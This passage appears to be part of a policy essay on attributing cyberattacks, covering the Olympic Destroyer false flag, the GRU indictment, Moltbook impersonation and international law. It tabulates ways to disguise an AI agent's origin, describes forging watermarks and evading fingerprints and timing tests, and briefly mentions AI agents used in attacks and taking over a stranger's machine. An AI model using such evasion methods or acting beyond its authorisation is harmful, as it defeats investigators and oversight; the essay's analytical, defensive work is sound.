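The Russian security company Kaspersky exposed the forgery on its research blog, Securelist. Microsoft's programming tools usually write a small hidden record into each Windows program they build, listing the tools used and how many components each produced. The record in Olympic Destroyer's file-erasing component was identical to one in a Lazarus program. If the record was genuine, the same people had probably built both.

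The record did not match its file. It described a program made with Visual Studio 6, Microsoft's toolkit from the late 1990s, but the file referred to a Windows component that did not exist then and contained start-up code that only Visual Studio 2010 produces. Kaspersky's analysts rebuilt a nearly identical program with the 2010 tools and got a completely different record. They concluded that somebody had deliberately copied the Lazarus record.

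They also found another version of the same component, which somebody in France had uploaded to a malware-scanning service on the day of the attack. It had a genuine build record and lacked the original's 60-minute delay before shutdown. Kaspersky thought the attackers had made it in a hurry and forgotten to add the fake record. Its timestamp, which could be forged, is 10:42 a.m., apparently Greenwich time. That is 7:42 p.m. in Korea, the time at which American prosecutors later said the main attack began.

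Exposing the forgery did not show who was responsible for it. In theory, North Korean hackers could have planted a clumsy imitation of their own work to appear framed, though that seems far-fetched. Kaspersky found that the attackers used the same privacy service and web-hosting company as Sofacy, a Russian-speaking group, but its *The Olympic False Flag* still called the attribution "an open question".

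### The indictment

In October 2020 a grand jury in Pittsburgh charged six officers of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Yuriy Sergeyevich Andrienko* (2020) alleges that two of them, Andrienko and Pliskin, helped write Olympic Destroyer. It also alleges that the hackers studied samples of Lazarus malware in the months before the attack so they could imitate it. The alleged motive was the International Olympic Committee's decision to bar Russian athletes from competing under their own flag because of state-sponsored doping.

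The British government blamed the same unit in *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020), which said the unit had tried to pose as both North Korean and Chinese hackers. SecurityWeek reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had "high confidence" in the finding.

The forensic work and the indictment support each other. Kaspersky's analysts showed from the file alone that somebody had copied a Lazarus record, and the prosecutors described people preparing to do that. Kaspersky's weaker clue pointed to Sofacy, which Western governments link to a different part of the GRU, so it suggested the right agency but the wrong unit.

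An indictment is an accusation, however, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) points out, and no trial has tested this one. If the allegations are true, the attack was Russia's act under Article 4, because military officers carried it out as part of their work. According to the indictment, one of the officers, Kovalev, also sent fraudulent emails to Russian estate agents and car dealers for apparent personal profit, and those emails would not normally count as Russia's acts.

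### How somebody could mislead investigators about an AI agent

A person who wants to disguise an AI agent's origin can choose among several deceptions, and different evidence would expose each of them.

| Deception | The likely mistake | Evidence that might expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating another operator's agent | Blaming the operator who was imitated | Details that the imitator got wrong, like the build record in Olympic Destroyer |
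| Stealing a credential | Treating the credential's owner as the person who authorised the act | The owner's records; use from an unfamiliar machine |
| Forging a watermark or provenance record | Believing that a particular company's model or device made a file | The company's own record of what it produced |
| Running a rival country's model | Blaming the rival country | Payment and account records, or evidence about the people involved |
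| A human posing as an agent | Believing that software acted by itself | Device logs, or timing that does not fit the software |

Imitation is probably easier with AI agents than it was with Olympic Destroyer. Many operators use the same few models and free programs, so thousands of agents will share much of what an investigator sees. An operator can also tell an agent to adopt another agent's name and writing style.

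A stolen credential is more persuasive than an imitation because it passes every technical check. Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian centrifuges, carried valid digital signatures made with keys stolen from two Taiwanese hardware companies. An investigator who trusted the signatures would have started in Taiwan. A stolen delegation credential would be equally misleading.

An attacker can mislead investigators without forging evidence by running a rival country's AI model. The traces of the model are genuine, but investigators would be wrong to infer the operator's nationality from them. Nobody blamed the United States when a suspected Chinese group used Claude, partly because Anthropic could examine the group's accounts. It could not have done so if the group had run a downloaded model.

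A human might pose as an agent to escape blame, claiming that the software acted alone. California's AB 316 makes that a poor strategy for a company, but the claim could still help an official deny that anyone gave an order.

### Moltbook

The forum Moltbook showed early on how hard it can be to tell agents from people. It opened on 28 January 2026 as a social network where only AI agents could post, and many of its users ran OpenClaw, the free software behind MJ Rathbun. Agents appeared to discuss their own consciousness, start a religion and call for the overthrow of humanity, and screenshots spread around the world.

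A security flaw let outsiders post as any agent on Moltbook. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the company's researchers found the site's database open to anyone on the internet, including the keys that controlled every account. They confirmed that they could alter content by editing a live post. Moltbook closed the last of the holes early on 1 February, hours after Wiz reported the problem. 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* reported that a second researcher had found it independently. Wiz showed that impersonation was possible but did not identify anyone who had done it.

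Closing the security hole did not stop people from posing as agents. The site claimed 1.5 million agents, but Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners, and a person could post under an agent's name without stealing anything. Gal Nagli, who led the Wiz research, said there was no way to verify whether an agent or a person had written a post (Huamani, 2026, *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*).

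Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate autonomous from human-prompted posting by timing. OpenClaw agents wake at set intervals, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post fairly regularly. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by their average length, and counted a result below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and one above 1.0 as a sign of human prompting. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent looked autonomous and 54.8 per cent human-influenced, with the rest in between. Li also examined six of the viral themes and traced none of them to a clearly autonomous agent.

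The best support for Li's method comes from what happened after the site shut down for about 44 hours over the security flaw. Owners had to reconnect their agents by hand, and accounts with irregular timing made up 87.7 per cent of those that posted in the first six hours, against 36.9 per cent overall, as one would expect if people were running them. But Li's other signals, such as promotional wording, had no significant relationship with timing. Li takes this to mean that timing and the other signals measure different kinds of human influence, though it could also mean that one of them measures very little. Anyone who knew about the timing test could also defeat it easily by scheduling posts at regular intervals.

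Even a reliable test would answer only part of the question. *When Agents Talk* (2026) notes that people write the settings that determine what Moltbook's agents promote and how they behave. It also found that some people had bypassed the site's checks on agents to run spam campaigns. An agent that posts without prompting may still be carrying out its owner's plan.

### Forged watermarks and fingerprints

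Some AI companies add a watermark, a hidden pattern that software can detect, to their models' output to help people identify AI-generated material. A forged watermark could make something appear to come from a company's model when it didn't.

In 2024 researchers at ETH Zurich reported in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* that outsiders could forge the watermarks in AI-generated text for under $50. Their attacks succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on average, against methods that experts had considered safe. The tests used downloadable models, so they do not show that every commercial watermark is equally weak.

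Model fingerprints are characteristic traces that a model leaves without anyone adding them. *Smudged Fingerprints* (2025) tested 14 ways of identifying which of 12 image generators had made a picture. Removing the traces was often easy, with success rates above 80 per cent when the attacker knew how the detector worked. Making a picture appear to come from another model was harder, and success varied widely between models. For now, a matching fingerprint is therefore some evidence that a model made a picture, though the lack of one does little to rule that model out.

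Cryptography makes signed provenance records harder to forge, but the device that signs them can still fail. In September 2025 Nikon suspended its photo authentication service after a user got one of its cameras to sign a picture that was not an authentic photograph, even though the cryptography had worked. Nikon later cancelled the certificates it had issued.

### What forgery does to the odds

Even occasional forgery can matter a lot, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a marker, such as a coding habit, appears in 90 per cent of state A's operations and 2 per cent of everyone else's. Before looking for it, investigators think there is a 20 per cent chance that state A carried out a new attack.

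Out of 1,000 such attacks, state A would be behind 200, and 180 of those would contain the marker. Other attackers would be behind 800, and 16 of those would contain it by coincidence. State A would therefore be responsible for 180 of the 196 attacks with the marker, or about 92 per cent.

If one in five of the other attackers forged the marker every time, 160 more attacks would carry a false marker. Of the remaining 640, about 13 would contain it by coincidence. State A would then be behind only 180 of the 353 attacks with the marker, or about 51 per cent.

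The general calculation is Bayes' rule:

P(A given the marker) = p × q ÷ (p × q + (1 − p) × r)

Here p is the starting probability, q is how often the marker appears in A's operations, and r is how often it appears in everyone else's. Forgery raises r from 0.02 to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.216.

Whether a second marker can restore investigators' confidence depends on whether the forgers could copy that one too. The table assumes that the second marker is as common as the first and independent of it.

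| Evidence found | Nobody forges | One in five other attackers forges |
|---|---|---|
| One marker | 92% | 51% |
| Two markers, and forgers copy both | 99.8% | 50% |
| Two markers, and forgers can copy only the first | 99.8% | 98% |

A long list of similarities can therefore be no stronger as evidence than one of them if the same forger could have copied them all. A single clue that is hard to copy, such as the match between the credentials that OpenAI and Hugging Face found separately, is much stronger evidence.

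The proportion of forgers is the hardest number to estimate, because investigators know only about the forgeries they have caught. It also depends on what investigators publish. Anthropic's critics had good reason to want the technical traces of the Chinese campaign, but forgers can copy published traces, as they did with the Lazarus file names. One compromise is to show everything to a few trusted outsiders and publish only clues that are hard to imitate.

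Forgery also helps guilty states, because a government facing a sound accusation can point to Olympic Destroyer and argue that somebody framed it. Talos warned that states could cite mistaken attributions by others to support their denials.

### What the law demands

International law has no agreed standard of proof for attributing an attack to a state. In the Bosnian genocide case, the International Court of Justice required "fully conclusive" evidence both for charges of exceptional gravity and for attributing the acts to Serbia. For the lesser charge of failing to prevent genocide, it required a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the accusation. Judges do not turn these phrases into percentages, but a 92 per cent probability would hardly be fully conclusive, because it leaves about one chance in twelve of blaming the wrong state.

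The Court has already considered markers on a weapon. In 1988 an American warship struck a mine in the Persian Gulf, and the United States attacked Iranian oil platforms in response. Its evidence that Iran had laid the mine included other mines found nearby with Iranian serial numbers. In its 2003 Oil Platforms judgment, the Court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". Serial numbers on a mine are at least as strong evidence as a copied line of code, so an accuser who had only the code would probably lose.

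Indirect evidence can be enough. In Corfu Channel, the Court accepted inferences about what Albania knew only if they left "no room for reasonable doubt", and it gave special weight to a series of linked facts that led logically to a single conclusion. The early clues about Olympic Destroyer fail that test because they pointed to three countries. The allegations in the indictment would come much closer to meeting it if prosecutors could prove them.

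The location of a computer is weak evidence too. The *Tallinn Manual* considers an operation's origin on a state's government systems "usually insufficient evidence" for attributing it to that state. Hackers can take over a ministry's server just as OpenAI's agents took over a stranger's machine. An AI agent running on a ministry's server should make investigators suspicious of the ministry, but they would still need to show who put it there.

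The best evidence is often secret. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) argues that any future standard should exclude claims based on classified evidence that the accused state cannot test. The paper does not otherwise explain how such a standard would work. The principle is fair, since a forged document in an intelligence file is as misleading as one in public. But the rule would also exclude valuable evidence. In February 2018 the anonymous officials apparently had the right answer while public researchers did not, and under this rule South Korea could not have relied on what the officials knew unless it was declassified.

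### Countermeasures against the wrong state

Mistaken attribution matters most when a government takes countermeasures based on it, because countermeasures are lawful only against the state responsible for the wrongful act. According to the International Law Commission's commentary on the Articles, a state that relies on its own assessment does so "at its own risk" and may itself be responsible for a wrongful act if the assessment is incorrect.

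Suppose South Korea had accepted the copied build record as proof and disabled a North Korean government network to force the North to pay for the damage. If that breached an obligation to North Korea, South Korea would have had no excuse, however convincing the forgery. It would have owed reparation, and North Korea could have taken countermeasures. The two countries have never signed a peace treaty, so the dispute might have spread beyond cyber operations. Russia would have escaped blame while two other states punished each other. Stejskal and Faix note in *Olympic Destroyer (2018)* that the Cyber Law Toolkit, an online collection of legal scenarios, uses the case to illustrate what it calls "Misattribution caused by deception".

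It seems right for the state that acts to bear this risk, because the accused state has done nothing wrong and cannot prevent the forgery. Before acting, a government must normally call on the other state to comply, give notice and offer to negotiate, which gives the accused state a chance to point out the mistake. But it can skip the notice and the offer if it must act urgently to protect its rights, and an attack by AI agents that lasts an afternoon is likely to look urgent.

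An automated defence would leave even less time to check the evidence. If a system struck back at whichever network an attack seemed to come from, a forger could choose its target. The people who deployed it could hardly claim to be surprised, since they would have known that attackers disguise their origin. A careful government would let software block traffic on its own network, which harms nobody abroad, and keep a person in charge of any action outside it.

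A state that does not know whom to blame can still expel diplomats or restrict trade, as long as no treaty forbids it, because unfriendly but lawful acts do not require proof. *A Case Study of the 2016 Korean Cyber Command Compromise* (2017) mentions that it may also plead necessity. That plea does not require another state to have done anything wrong, but the action must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger, and must not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state. Necessity might cover cutting off a foreign server that was about to shut down a hospital, but it would not cover punishing the server's owner afterwards.

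### The Tripartite Attribution Framework

*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Tripartite Attribution Framework for cyber operations by autonomous systems. It divides attribution into three levels that need separate proof. The first, technical attribution, requires several independent forensic markers that together indicate which state's system acted. The second requires a record identifying the unit or commander who deployed it. The third requires proof that the commander knew, or should have known, what kind of acts the system would carry out and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent unlawful ones. The paper adds a fourth, political level, at which a parliamentary committee would review the evidence.

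Malik and colleagues apply the framework to Stuxnet, NotPetya and Volt Typhoon, a campaign in which hackers the United States links to China kept access to American infrastructure for years. They rate technical attribution as strong for Stuxnet, resolved for NotPetya and weak for Volt Typhoon, whose hackers avoided leaving distinctive traces by using tools already on their victims' systems. In their summary table, none of the three cases meets the second or third level, but they also write that legal attribution is "eventually resolvable" in two of them, which does not fit the table.

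The framework is right to separate these questions and to require more than one marker. But Olympic Destroyer suggests that its test for NotPetya is too easy to meet. One of its markers is the reuse of Mimikatz, the free tool that misleadingly linked Olympic Destroyer to a Chinese group. Another is file-erasing code that resembled code from earlier Russian attacks, but the GRU itself allegedly imitated another group's erasing code. The third, an overlap in the servers the hackers used, is better evidence, though attackers can hijack servers too. If accurate, the naming of individual officers supports the case against Russia more than any of these markers.

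The other two levels require more than the law of state responsibility does. If officers of Unit 74455 wrote and launched NotPetya as part of their duties, it was Russia's act, even if no one finds the order. The paper acknowledges that Article 4 works this way, but its second level still requires a deployment record. The third concerns the guilt of an individual commander, which need not be proved in a claim against a state. A government that treated all three levels as necessary would let a state escape responsibility by keeping its files secret.

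The cases are also weaker evidence about AI than the paper implies. Stuxnet and NotPetya followed instructions that programmers had written in advance. Malik and colleagues call Volt Typhoon "AI-driven", but Microsoft, which described the campaign in 2023, reported people typing commands by hand. The framework has not yet been tested on an operation like the one Anthropic disclosed, in which the agents chose many of the steps.

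### Proposals for an international attribution body

An independent organisation could investigate attacks and publish its findings, so that other countries would not have to trust the victim's intelligence service. Microsoft has promoted the idea since 2016. A 2017 RAND report commissioned by Microsoft proposed a consortium of technical and academic experts that would exclude governments to avoid political pressure. The lawyers Yuval Shany and Michael Schmitt examined a possible international mechanism in 2020, but governments have not created one.

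The closest precedent is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose member states voted in 2018, over Russia's opposition, to let it identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. Its investigators have since found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the Syrian air force carried out several attacks. That standard is lower than the one the International Court of Justice would require for the gravest charges, but it is public and consistent, and governments can decide what to do with the findings.

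An attribution body would also become a target. The 2020 indictment alleges that in April 2018, two months after the Olympics, the same GRU unit sent nearly 40 deceptive emails to addresses at the chemical weapons organisation, which was helping Britain investigate the poisoning of a former Russian spy. An intruder could plant evidence as well as steal it, so the body would need to keep sealed copies of its evidence elsewhere.

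For attacks by AI agents, the body's usefulness would depend on whether it could get logs. RAND's consortium would have had no power to demand them. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack got the logs only because OpenAI invited them in. A country that has just been accused is unlikely to do the same.

A treaty could oblige governments to make companies preserve and hand over records after a serious attack. The states most likely to launch covert operations would probably not sign, but the body could still be useful without them, because developers and cloud providers in member countries hold much of the relevant evidence. The body could at least tell a government that its evidence was forged before the government acted on it. Powerful states with good intelligence agencies may see little need for this, but smaller states that cannot check an ally's accusation themselves have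 more to gain.
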